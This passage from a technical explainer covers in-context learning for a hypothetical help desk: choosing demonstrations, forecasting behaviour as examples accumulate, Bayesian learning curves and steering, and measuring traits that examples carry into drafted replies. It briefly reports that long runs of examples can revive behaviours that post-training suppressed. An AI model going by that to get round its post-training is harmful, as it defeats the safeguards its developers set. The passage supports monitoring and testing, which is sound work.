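With r = 0.3 and K = 5, the chance that at least one set fails is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Reaching 95% takes nine sets when r is 0.3 and 29 when r is 0.1. The formula doesn't apply to five reorderings of the same tickets, because they share their content and may all fail together.

The overseer also can't tell from the 83% which of the five sets works. Without the right label, the employee sees only five answers, perhaps two URGENT and three ROUTINE. With two labels and r = 0.3, a majority vote of the five answers is right only 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt. A majority vote helps only when r is above one half. Agreement among the answers doesn't prove them correct either, since a query with a success rate near zero will get the same wrong label almost every time. But agreement does help someone who only wants to predict what the model will say.

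### Judging a set before using it

Wang and colleagues built DiSP, a system that tries to identify a set of examples that works for a query, without running the main model on every candidate set. They reasoned that it is easier to judge whether a given set will work than to search for the best one.

To train it, they took queries with known answers and ran the main model on each one with 20 random sets. Each set had one demonstration per label, in random order. The success rates placed the queries in four levels of difficulty, which Wang and colleagues call l1, l2, l3 and lx:

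| Level | Success rate | Judge | Most sets considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (l1) | 75% or more | language model with 110 million weights | 10 |
| Medium (l2) | 30% to under 75% | language model with 330 million weights | 20 |
| Brittle (l3) | 10% to under 30% | classifier that reads the main model's activations | 30 |
| Very hard (lx) | under 10% | none | 1 |

With twenty trials, a query can end up in the wrong level. A query with a true rate of 50% will measure below 30% about 2% of the time, but one with a true rate close to 30% could easily fall on either side.

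Once trained, the system handles a new query in steps:

1. A small language model, the router, reads the query alone and predicts its level.
2. If it predicts "very hard", the main model answers with one random set, and the system attaches the warning HARD_QUERY.
3. Otherwise the system draws a random set, and the judge for that level estimates the chance that the main model will answer correctly with it.
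4. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the system stops searching and the main model answers with that set. If not, it draws another.
5. If the judge rejects every set up to the limit, the main model answers with a random one and the system attaches the warning NO_GOOD_DEMO.

If 10% of random example sets work for a query, the chance that 30 of them include none that works is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Even when the 30 include a working set, the judge must still recognise it. Wang and colleagues prove that if the judge's estimates are never off by more than ε, any set it accepts at threshold τ has a true chance of success of at least τ − ε. The proof is simple, but nobody can check whether the estimates for a new query are that accurate.

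They tested the system on five classification datasets, which covered types of question, two kinds of sentiment rating, news topics and the relation between two sentences. The table gives average accuracy:

| Demonstrations | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Random | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| Chosen for words shared with the query | 74.8% | 80.5% |
| Chosen by DiSP | 77.6% | 82.9% |

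For Llama, adding any demonstrations at all accounted for 6.9 of the 11.2 points gained over zero-shot, and the judging added the other 4.3. The gain over random demonstrations was 5.4 points on classifying types of question, where about 28% of queries were medium or brittle, and 2.6 points on classifying the relation between sentences, where about 11% were. This difference would be expected if choosing demonstrations mainly helps medium and brittle queries. Training and testing the system took 6.8 minutes of computing per dataset on average, compared with 14 to 158 minutes for three other learned methods.

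The warnings are the most useful part for an overseer. The system attached one to 2.2% of queries, and 88.3% of those were actually very hard, so a warning is a good reason to send a ticket to a person. But very hard queries made up about 17% of all queries, averaged over the datasets and both models, so the warnings caught only about one in nine of them. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

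### Estimating accuracy without labelled test data

An earlier method predicts a model's accuracy on a whole task instead of its success on one query. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) ran the model on a task's unlabelled questions and recorded its confidence in each answer. For multiple-choice questions, confidence is the probability of the chosen answer divided by the total probability of all the options. They sorted the confidence scores from lowest to highest and took the values at evenly spaced positions. They trained a second, much smaller model on other tasks with known answers to estimate accuracy from these values.

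Fu and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of four models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, and three collections of question-answering tasks. With the best type of small model, the estimates were off by 5.9 points on average. The average error for each combination ranged from 2.5 to 11.5 points. They calculated that the method saved labelling about 40 test questions per task.

Some of the small errors are easy to achieve. One of the models averaged 27% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. Using its average accuracy on other subjects as the prediction gave an error of 3.5 points, slightly better than the 3.8 points from its confidence profile. The confidence-profile method was also poor at choosing between prompts. On average, the prompts it picked gave only 15.6% of the improvement possible with the best available prompt.

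Both methods need many labelled trials on the same model. To train DiSP on 1,000 tickets, the help desk would have to label them all and run the model 20,000 times. Wang and colleagues warn that changing the prompt format or the pool of examples usually means collecting the data again. Changing the model matters too, because on the task about the relation between sentences, 25.8% of queries were very hard for Llama but only 9.9% were for Qwen. Signals that are easier to collect may not work. *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (Osman, Merrett and Middleton, 2026) found that simple statistics of a model's activations were barely related to how useful an example was.

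Neither method has been shown to work for free-form text, such as a draft reply to a customer. Wang and colleagues tested only classification, and Fu and colleagues tested only multiple-choice and short-answer questions. A draft can be accurate but rude, so someone would have to define success before a judge could learn to predict it. Fu and colleagues also left out post-trained models, partly because post-training can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

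An easier option for the help desk's ticket sorting is to have an employee label 40 typical tickets, which takes about an hour, and run them through the prompt. This gives an estimate about as good as the one from Fu and colleagues' method, with a margin of error that the employee can calculate.

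## Forecasting what happens as examples are added

The measurements so far apply to prompts with a fixed number of demonstrations, but a prompt can grow during use. Suppose the help desk uses the unusual labels described earlier, with PRIORITY 1 for its slowest queue and PRIORITY 2 for its fastest, and gives no written explanation. Whenever an employee approves or corrects a label, the software adds that ticket to the prompt as a demonstration. The prompt holds five demonstrations on Monday morning and may hold 20 by the afternoon.

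An employee who tests the model with five demonstrations needs to know whether the result will still hold with 20. Predicting this requires a curve that relates the model's behaviour to the number of demonstrations. The best-developed theory of this curve uses Bayes' rule and treats each demonstration as evidence about which task the model faces.

### Demonstrations as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why training on ordinary documents would produce in-context learning. They assumed that a hidden concept shapes each training document. For instance, a biography often gives a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. A model that has learned to infer such concepts from documents can also infer one from a prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and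 ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability of coming next.

In this account, the model starts with a prior, which reflects how common each concept was in training. The demonstrations turn the prior into a posterior, the probability of each concept given the prompt. The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts, weighted by the posterior:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

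A set of n demonstrations multiplies the odds of a rival concept against the right one by exp(n × r), where r is the average, per demonstration, of log(P(demonstration | rival) / P(demonstration | right concept)). This average is negative whenever the right concept predicts the demonstrations better. If r is −0.5, ten demonstrations multiply the rival's odds by e^−5, or about 0.007.

A prompt differs from ordinary text, though, because it jumps from one demonstration to the next. In a biography, "German" may be followed by "physicist" but hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps introduce errors into the model's inference about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still approach the best possible ones as the number of demonstrations grows without limit, provided that each demonstration reveals more about the concept than the jumps obscure. Longer demonstrations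 make this condition easier to meet. The proof also assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that training included the concept in the prompt.

Small networks trained on GINC, an artificial dataset with five concepts, became more accurate as the number and length of the demonstrations increased. Accuracy did not rise when training had covered only one concept, and the networks failed on prompts from concepts they had never seen. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In some settings a few demonstrations gave worse results than none, perhaps because the prompt's unfamiliar layout lowers accuracy until there are enough demonstrations to outweigh it. An overseer therefore can't assume that adding demonstrations will always raise accuracy.

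In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua proved a related result for a limited number of demonstrations and an imperfectly trained model. In their setting, the weight of rival tasks shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, even with randomly flipped labels, because the inputs alone can reveal the task. This may partly explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments.

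None of this proves that a commercial model follows Bayes' rule on an ordinary prompt, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out. The proofs cover idealised training data, and the closest matches with exact Bayesian predictions come from small transformers on controlled tasks.

The account does show why a forecaster should consider how much evidence the examples provide, rather than count lines of text. On the arithmetic task described earlier, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* found that an ideal learner's evidence grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but only if some of them were identifying, meaning that they helped distinguish between possible rules. At the help desk, a ticket marked PRIORITY 1 supports the company's convention only if the ticket is plainly not urgent.

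### From Bayes' rule to a learning curve

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turns this account into a formula that a forecaster can fit to data. The simplest case has two tasks. Task 1 is the one the examples demonstrate, here the company's convention, and task 0 is the default, here the usual meaning of the labels.

Before any demonstrations, the tasks have prior probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₀, which add up to 1. Task 1 gives a typical demonstration the probability p₁, and task 0 gives the same demonstration the probability p₀. If the demonstrations are independent and equally informative, n of them have a probability of p₁^n under task 1 and p₀^n under task 0. Bayes' rule then gives

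P(task 1 | n demonstrations) = ρ₁p₁^n / (ρ₁p₁^n + ρ₀p₀^n)

To predict the next answer, multiply the posterior of each task by the probability that the task gives to another answer of the demonstrated kind, and add the two products. This raises each exponent in the numerator by one:

P(next answer fits) = (ρ₁p₁^(n+1) + ρ₀p₀^(n+1)) / (ρ₁p₁^n + ρ₀p₀^n)

Real demonstrations consist of several tokens and differ in how much they reveal. Arora and colleagues therefore multiplied n by an efficiency, K, which they estimated from the data:

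P(next answer fits) = (ρ₁p₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₀p₀^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁p₁^(Kn) + ρ₀p₀^(Kn))

Suppose the company's convention has a prior of 2%, and each reading of the labels gives 90% to the label it favours and 10% to the other, so p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.1. With no demonstrations, the model gives the company's label a probability of about 12%. Reaching 85% takes three demonstrations if K is 1 and ten if K is 0.3. Further demonstrations cannot raise the probability above p₁, which is 90%.

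### How well the formula extrapolates

Arora and colleagues trained small networks on their own version of the GINC data and measured how the probability of the right answer rose with the number of demonstrations. They fitted their law and three standard curves to all the points, and separately to only the first 5%, testing the second set of fits on the remaining 95%. Their error measure is the typical prediction error divided by the average true probability, so 0.05 means that predictions were off by about 5% of that average.

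| Curve | Error, fitted to all points | Error on the rest, fitted to the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Bayesian law, unsimplified | 0.027 | 0.182 |

When fitted to all the points, the curves did nearly equally well, with the logistic curve slightly ahead. The Bayesian law did better only at extrapolation, which is what forecasting requires. It again extrapolated best in a second set of networks with a different training schedule, with an error of 0.047 against 0.073 for the power law.

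The unsimplified law, in the bottom row, estimates a separate probability for every pair of tasks, so with five tasks it has 31 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 for the simplified law. The extra numbers helped it match the points used to fit it but made its predictions for the other points much worse. The method of simplification also mattered, since another version with 16 numbers had an extrapolation error of 0.060, barely better than the power law's.

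The estimated values made sense on the artificial data. The priors were roughly equal, matching the training data, in which the five sources were equally common. K generally rose with the length of each demonstration, so longer examples, which carry more information, had more effect.

The advantage disappeared on real models. Arora and colleagues fitted the curves to seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights, on reasoning questions and tests of conduct. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for the logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Errors varied far more between models than between curves, from about 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.29 for Gemma 2B. The comparison measured how well the curves fitted the data, not how well they extrapolated. Arora and colleagues therefore wrote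 that their results were compatible with Bayesian learning but did not prove it.

The law can also describe what post-training does. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their small networks on one of the five sources, modest amounts of training changed the priors strongly but preserved most of what the networks had learned about each source. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. Training on preferred and rejected outputs disturbed more of what the networks had learned, and with enough of this training every curve fitted worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, too, post-training seemed mainly to lower the priors of unwanted behaviours, so a long run of examples can revive the suppressed behaviour.

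### The crossover point

The crossover point is easiest to find on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. A forecaster can convert back with

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

On this scale the Bayesian posterior is a straight line, because each demonstration adds the same amount, K × log(p₁/p₀). In practice, later demonstrations tend to add less than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allowed for this by assuming that the evidence from the nth demonstration shrinks in proportion to n^(−a). Adding up N such contributions gives a total that grows roughly as N^(1 − a), so their formula is

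log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b + g × N^(1 − a)

N is the number of demonstrations, and b is the log-odds with no demonstrations, which represents the prior. g sets the strength of the evidence, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns from further demonstrations diminish. An earlier equation in the same paper gives both terms the opposite sign, which would make the demonstrated behaviour less likely with every example, so anyone fitting the curve should use the final model, whose signs are shown here.

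The crossover comes where the log-odds reach zero:

N* = (−b / g)^(1 / (1 − a))

Bigelow and colleagues also included steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the language model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. In their model, steering with strength m adds s × m to the log-odds, where s measures how strongly the behaviour responds. Steering therefore works like a change in b and moves the crossover earlier or later.

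They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about personal attitudes. The answers in the demonstrations all fitted one set of attitudes, usually one that the model rarely expresses by default. At each of 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, they averaged the model's behaviour over 100 random sequences, and repeated this at different steering strengths. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points.

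The formula did about as well on other models. The correlation for behaviour was 0.98 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 on Gemma-2-9B, and the correlation for crossover points was 0.91 and 0.97, respectively. Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 for behaviour, but it switched after only a few examples, so a crossover point measured on a small model may overestimate how many examples a larger model needs. The correlation was 0.96 on financial news with three permuted sentiment labels, the task closest to the PRIORITY case, and 0.87 for attitudes that the model already tended to express.

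These figures are less useful for forecasting than they look. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula on nine-tenths of the steering strengths and predicted the rest, so the fit used results from every prompt length. The test therefore doesn't show that a formula fitted to results from short prompts can predict results for long ones. Correlation also ignores constant errors, since predictions that were all ten points too high would still correlate perfectly with the actual results.

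How well the formula fits also depends on the choice of tasks. Bigelow and colleagues picked behaviours that they expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 demonstrations, and each test had only two possible outcomes, the demonstrated behaviour and everything else. A behaviour that levels off at 70% would not fit the formula. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) allows for this by adding a starting and a final accuracy to a similar curve, which it applies to models that learn the structure of a graph from their prompt. It also proposes that b depends on complexity, so that a model needs more evidence to adopt a more complicated structure.

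The formula describes averages better than single prompts. If the average rate is 50% because half the prompts have already switched, each prompt switches more sharply than the average curve suggests, and the formula doesn't predict when a given prompt will switch.

### What a test with five examples can miss

In an invented case, b = −4, g = 0.8 and a = 0.3. With no demonstrations, the model follows the company's convention about 2% of the time. With five, N^(1 − a) is 5^0.7, or 3.09, so the log-odds are −4 + 0.8 × 3.09 = −1.53 and the probability is about 18%. The crossover formula gives (4 / 0.8)^(1 / 0.7), or about 10, so the probability reaches about 50% at ten demonstrations. At 20 it is about 93%.

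Suppose an employee runs the test on Monday morning with five demonstrations in the prompt, and the model follows the convention on only 18% of tickets. The employee concludes that the model is ignoring the demonstrations and has the software swap the two labels in every answer. This works fairly well at first, since 82% of the swapped labels are right. By the afternoon, the model, software and rule are the same, but the prompt has 20 demonstrations. The model now follows the convention 93% of the time, so the swap makes about 93% of the labels wrong.

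Drawing a straight line through the results at zero and five would not have helped much. It gives 34% at ten demonstrations and 66% at 20. Fitting the right formula to short prompts is not enough either, because such prompts contain little information about a. Each row below has b = −4, with g chosen so that the curve passes through 18% at five demonstrations:

| Value of a | 2 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples | Crossover |
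|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 18% | 72% | over 99% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 18% | 50% | 93% | 10 |
| 0.6 | 9% | 18% | 32% | 57% | 17 |

In a test of 40 tickets with two demonstrations, the top row predicts that about two answers will follow the convention, and the bottom row predicts about four. Chance could easily produce that difference. If the provider reveals the probability of each label, the employee can calculate the log-odds directly and needs fewer tickets. The forecast still depends on the formula holding beyond the tested range, so a test with five demonstrations can miss a sharp change that comes soon afterwards.

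The formula also shows that a low starting rate gives little protection. If b were −8 instead of −4, the model without demonstrations would follow the convention only about once in 3,000 answers, less than a fiftieth as often. Yet the crossover would move only from 10 to 27 demonstrations. Differences in b and g might explain part of the wide range of crossover points that Camassa and Shiller found for instructions.

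### Recognising a task or learning a new one

A Bayesian learner with a fixed list of tasks can only choose among the tasks on its list. According to a rival account, the model builds a rule from the examples. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) argues that the layers of a transformer can carry out gradient descent, the same procedure developers use to train the model. Gradient descent starts from some rule, measures the rule's errors on the examples, and adjusts the rule slightly to reduce them.

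For the simple rule y = w × x, one step is

new w = w + η × Σ(yᵢ − w × xᵢ) × xᵢ

where the sum runs over the demonstrations and η sets the size of the step. Take two demonstrations, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4), and start with w = 0 and η = 0.1. The first step gives w = 1, the second 1.5 and the third 1.75, approaching the right value of 2. The model's own weights stay fixed. What changes from layer to layer is an estimate of w inside its activations. The researchers constructed layers that perform such steps and found good evidence that simplified transformers arrive at the same construction when trained on simple regression tasks.

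*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) keeps the general idea but argues that transformers use a different procedure, a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the example above, such a method can reach w = 2 in one step.

If a model builds its rule in this way, an overseer might expect its errors to shrink gradually and expect it to do some tasks that weren't in its training. This account has no formula for when a help-desk model will change how it interprets a label. On simple regression, the two accounts can also lead to nearly the same predictions, because the line that best fits the examples is usually close to the one a Bayesian learner with a broad prior would choose. An overseer may not be able to tell from a learning curve alone which procedure produced it.

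Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether a network is limited to the tasks from its training. Each task was a hidden set of eight numbers that turned inputs into outputs, and the network was given up to 16 noisy examples of it. They varied how many different tasks the training included and compared the network with two ideal predictors. One uses only the training tasks and weights each by exp(−E / 2σ²), where E is the sum of its squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other, ridge regression, allows any set of eight numbers.

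With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the predictor that knows only those tasks. It did very well on them and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Further training tied the network more closely to its training tasks below the threshold and made it better at new tasks above it. The researchers called this behaviour non-Bayesian because an ideal learner that took the training tasks as its prior would have kept treating every task as one of them. Xie and colleagues trained their networks on only five concepts, so the networks' failure on unseen concepts fits this pattern.

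Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replied that both ideal predictors are Bayesian but have different priors. The memorising predictor takes the training tasks as its prior, and the generalising one takes the whole distribution from which those tasks came. Wurgaft and colleagues described a network as a weighted mixture of the two. Memorising gives smaller errors in training, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. The log-odds of memorising against generalising are

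γ × T^(1 − α) × (advantage in error) − (penalty for complexity)

where T is the amount of training, γ sets how fast evidence builds up, and α makes its returns diminish. Bigelow and colleagues later used the same kind of discount for demonstrations. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises. Later, the advantage in error can win, and the network loses some of its ability to handle new tasks.

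Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers in each type of task, across checkpoints from 11 training runs, and closely predicted the networks' outputs, including under conditions left out of the fit. In linear regression, the predictions explained 97% of the variation on average. They concluded that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions about the prior. If a forecaster may choose the prior after seeing the behaviour, almost any behaviour counts as Bayesian, so the claim is informative here only because the same three numbers had to work across many conditions. The claim also rests on artificial tasks with two plausible strategies and on a rough estimate of complexity.

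More recently, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* explained the change from generalising to memorising without assuming two competing strategies. It analyses kernel machines, simple learners whose internal features stay fixed during training. They first learn the average of the training tasks, then a rough version of the general solution, and only later the finer statistics that distinguish individual tasks, so on this view generalising is an intermediate stage of memorising.

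The researchers tested this by training transformers on a set of 256 tasks that they had altered to remove its kurtosis, a statistic that depends on how many extreme values a distribution has. These transformers kept generalising throughout training, while others trained on 256 tasks with ordinary kurtosis began to memorise. The number of training tasks alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model can learn a new one. The theory covers only linear regression, and nobody has shown that it holds for language.

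Although a customer can't count the tasks in a commercial model's training data or measure their statistics, the dispute still affects how the help desk should interpret a poor result. A model that fails with five demonstrations may have too little evidence to favour a task it knows, or it may be unable to learn the task from a prompt. More demonstrations should help only in the first case. If performance stays flat from 5 to 40 informative demonstrations, that suggests the model can't learn the task from a prompt, although a very strong prior could produce the same result.

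### When order and the model's own answers matter

The formulas of Arora and Bigelow depend on the number of demonstrations but not on their order. That is correct for an ideal learner if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The order effects measured earlier show that real models depart from this ideal.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested another consequence, the martingale property. If a model is given some data and then generates more, its average prediction should stay the same, because its own output contains no new information about the world. For example, suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the next ticket is urgent, then generates that ticket and predicts the one after. If its new prediction is 62% when the generated ticket is urgent and 57% when it is not, the average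 is 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 57% = 60%, which is unchanged. If the two predictions are 66% and 60%, the average rises to 63.6%, even though the model has received no new information.

Falck and colleagues illustrate the danger with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a model to fill in the other 50 so that it can decide whether to stop early. If the model violates the martingale property, its forecast for the trial can depend on the order in which it generates the missing results.

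Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on artificial data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' predictions stayed the same on average as they generated short continuations, but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way that Bayesian learning requires. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The models are old, but the tests are simple enough to repeat on a new one.

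The finding rules out exact Bayesian inference in those experiments, but a Bayesian curve may still be useful for averages. Bigelow and colleagues reported that their formula fits averages better than raw behaviour. Averaging over random orders removes much of the effect of any one order. A forecast from the formula should therefore be for the average rate over many prompts, and a prediction for a single prompt needs a wider margin.

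Because of this drift, the model's behaviour could change if the help desk's software added the model's own labels to the prompt unchecked, even though no person had supplied new information. Only labels that an employee has confirmed should become demonstrations.

### Measuring the curve for the help desk

The safest approach is to test the model at the lengths the prompt will reach. If the prompt could grow to 40 demonstrations, the employee might test it with 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. Testing 40 tickets at each length would take 280 answers. Each ticket should get a new random set of demonstrations, so that one unlucky choice or order doesn't distort all the results at that length. The tickets should all be clearly urgent or clearly not, so that the company's convention and the usual meaning predict different labels.

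The employee can then fit the formula of Bigelow and colleagues to the results for up to ten demonstrations and predict the rates at 20 and 40. If the predictions are close to the measured rates, the formula is a reasonable guide for the lengths in between. If they are far off, the employee should rely on the measurements and test more lengths around the point where behaviour changes. If the curve levels off below 100%, the formula needs a ceiling.

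In the invented case above, the results would rise from 18% to 93% between 5 and 20 demonstrations, which is too wide a gap to leave untested. Testing 7, 12 and 15 demonstrations as well would locate the crossover more closely. The company could also avoid the change by starting the prompt with 30 confirmed tickets, since the curve is nearly flat at that point, and having the software remove the oldest demonstration each time it adds a new one.

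## Checking generated text for traits the examples were not meant to teach

The help desk now wants the model to draft replies to customers as well as sort their tickets. A label is either right or wrong, but replies also vary in length, tone, format, recurring phrases and the kind of person who seems to have written them. The example replies in the prompt have all of these traits, including some that nobody chose.

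### Six replies that open with an apology

An employee copies six real replies from a week when a fault produced many complaints. Three of them are:

```
I was charged twice this month. -> We are so sorry about this. We have refunded the second payment.
The app closes whenever I open a file. -> We are so sorry about this. Please install today's update.
My order arrived without the cable. -> We are so sorry about this. A new cable is on its way.
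```

The openings fit two rules: apologise to everyone, or apologise when something has gone wrong. Testing the model on tickets where nothing has gone wrong, such as a request for a manual, can show which rule it follows.

The six replies share other traits too. Each has two short sentences, with no lists or questions. Several read as if the writer can issue refunds or send parts. A model that picks up this trait may tell a customer "We have refunded the second payment" when nobody has, which is a worse error than a stray apology.

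### Measuring each trait with and without the examples

Someone who did not choose the examples should list what they have in common, then compare them with a few dozen ordinary replies from the company. A trait that appears in all six examples but only some of the ordinary replies is probably an accident. Each trait on the list then needs a measure:

| Trait | What to measure in each draft |
|---|---|
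| Apology | whether the first sentence contains one |
| Length | number of words, and words per sentence |
| Format | whether it has a heading, a list or bold text |
| Recurring phrases | whether it repeats four or more words in a row from an example |
| Implied author | whether it reports an action that nobody has taken |

Software can check the first four, but a person has to check the last. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses similar measures of length and format, and adds the frequency of function words such as "the" and "of", which reflect style more than topic. No single measure is enough to catch every change. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has models write encyclopedia articles, changing the persona in the prompt changed the wording substantially, and one model also produced almost entirely different section headings. The frequencies of function words stayed nearly the same, so checking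 them alone would have missed these changes.

The employee next has the model draft replies to 40 complaints and 40 routine tickets under several versions of the prompt, all with the same instruction. One version replaces the examples with unrelated text of the same length. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) uses random text in this way, because prompts with examples were five to eight times as long as those without, and length alone can affect a model. Here are some invented results:

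| Material in the prompt | Complaints: drafts with an apology | Routine tickets: drafts with an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 31 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 30 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Six complaints, all with an apology | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| The same six with neutral openings | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Three complaints with an apology, three routine tickets without | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

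With the original examples, the model apologises in 27 of the 40 routine drafts (95% Wilson interval 52% to 80%). Without examples, it apologises in two (1% to 17%). The unrelated text has almost no effect, so the content of the examples causes the apologies.

The fourth version changes only the apology. Deleting it would also shorten every reply, so the employee replaces it with neutral openings of about the same length, each worded differently to avoid a new recurring phrase. This removes the stray apologies, but the model now apologises for complaints less often than it did with no examples. The last version works better because its examples show when an apology is appropriate.

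For a trait such as length, the employee can compare the two drafts of each ticket. If the examples shorten the 40 drafts by an average of 58 words, and the differences have a standard deviation of 30 words, the 95% interval is 58 ± 1.96 × 30/√40, or about 49 to 67 words.

Varying one trait at a time takes five prompts for four traits, while testing every combination takes 16. The smaller design can miss cases in which two traits matter only together. Its results also may not hold if the prompt is reworded. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a described person at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how far the log-odds of an answer moved. These effects often helped to predict answers to new questions. But after the researchers reworded the prompt, estimates fitted to the new wording predicted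 better than the old ones in all six models they compared. Changing only the examples often worsened predictions less. The employee should therefore repeat the measurements after rewriting the instruction.

### How much style a few examples carry

A model can copy a single example sentence from its prompt into many of its outputs. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes building a system that writes special education plans. One prompt used in this work included the sample remark "Teacher, what should we do about this", and GPT-5.4 repeated it in more than 25 of 60 generated conversations, although the prompt also asked for variety. Filters reduced such phrases to below 10% of the final batch, but the paper concludes that only removing literal examples from the prompt would eliminate them. This observation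 comes from development rather than a controlled experiment, but the phrase is specific enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Subtler traits carry over less reliably. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five texts by an ordinary writer and a summary of a sixth, and asked them to write the sixth in the same style. The researchers used about 400 writers. One of their tests was a classifier that judges whether two texts have the same author. It accepted this share of GPT-4o's imitations:

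| Kind of text | Summary only | Summary and five examples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blog posts | 8% | 19% |

The second column shows 95% success on news, but little of that came from the examples, because the models did nearly as well without them. The summaries probably helped, because they contained the writer's usual subjects. Blog posts improved most in relative terms but still mostly failed. Giving the models up to ten examples instead of two made little difference. The models are old, so a current one may do better, and the study had no large-scale test with human readers.

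A model can also exaggerate a style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) gives an example in which models continued a human text. A Llama model stayed close to the original, while GPT-4.5 used many more descriptive adjectives. One example can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to compare the drafts with the demonstrations as well as with drafts written without them, in case the model, for instance, apologises twice where the demonstrations apologise once.

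### Asking for a level of formality

The employee might try to correct the tone by asking for a certain level of formality and complaining when a draft misses it. In *GenCtrl* (2026), Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues at Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford tested how well this works by asking three small models for a story at a random level of formality between 0 and 1. A separate program scored the story's formality. The model then received the requested level, the score and a statement that the story was too formal or too informal, and tried again, for five rounds in all.

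The researchers counted a model as fully controllable if it could reach each level of formality, within a tolerance of 0.1, from at least 90% of the opening prompts. A model could meet this standard without scoring 0.3 when asked for 0.3, as long as some request produced a score near 0.3. They therefore measured separately how closely the output followed the request.

Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five rounds, and all of them leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached every level by the fifth round, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B followed requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09. Qwen and Gemma covered more levels with five examples and one round than with no examples and five rounds, but SmolLM3 covered fewer.

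The models often overshot. For example, after feedback that a story was too formal, they could produce one that was too informal. In Qwen and Gemma, overshooting was more visible with examples than without. An employee who asks for a less apologetic draft may therefore get a cold one, and should measure the new draft instead of assuming that it hasn't gone past the target.

The study's examples have accidental traits. The task is to write a story, but each example is a single sentence of four to ten words, such as "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" for 100% formal and "hey man how's it goin" for 0%. The two most formal examples are also the longest, so a model could link formality to length. Cheng and colleagues scored only formality in this task, so the result doesn't show whether the examples also shortened the stories.

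Larger models came closer to the requested level but were still imprecise. In a test of Qwen models with no examples in the prompt, the largest, with 14 billion weights, missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for the prompts, scorer and requests they used.

### Inferring a person from scattered facts

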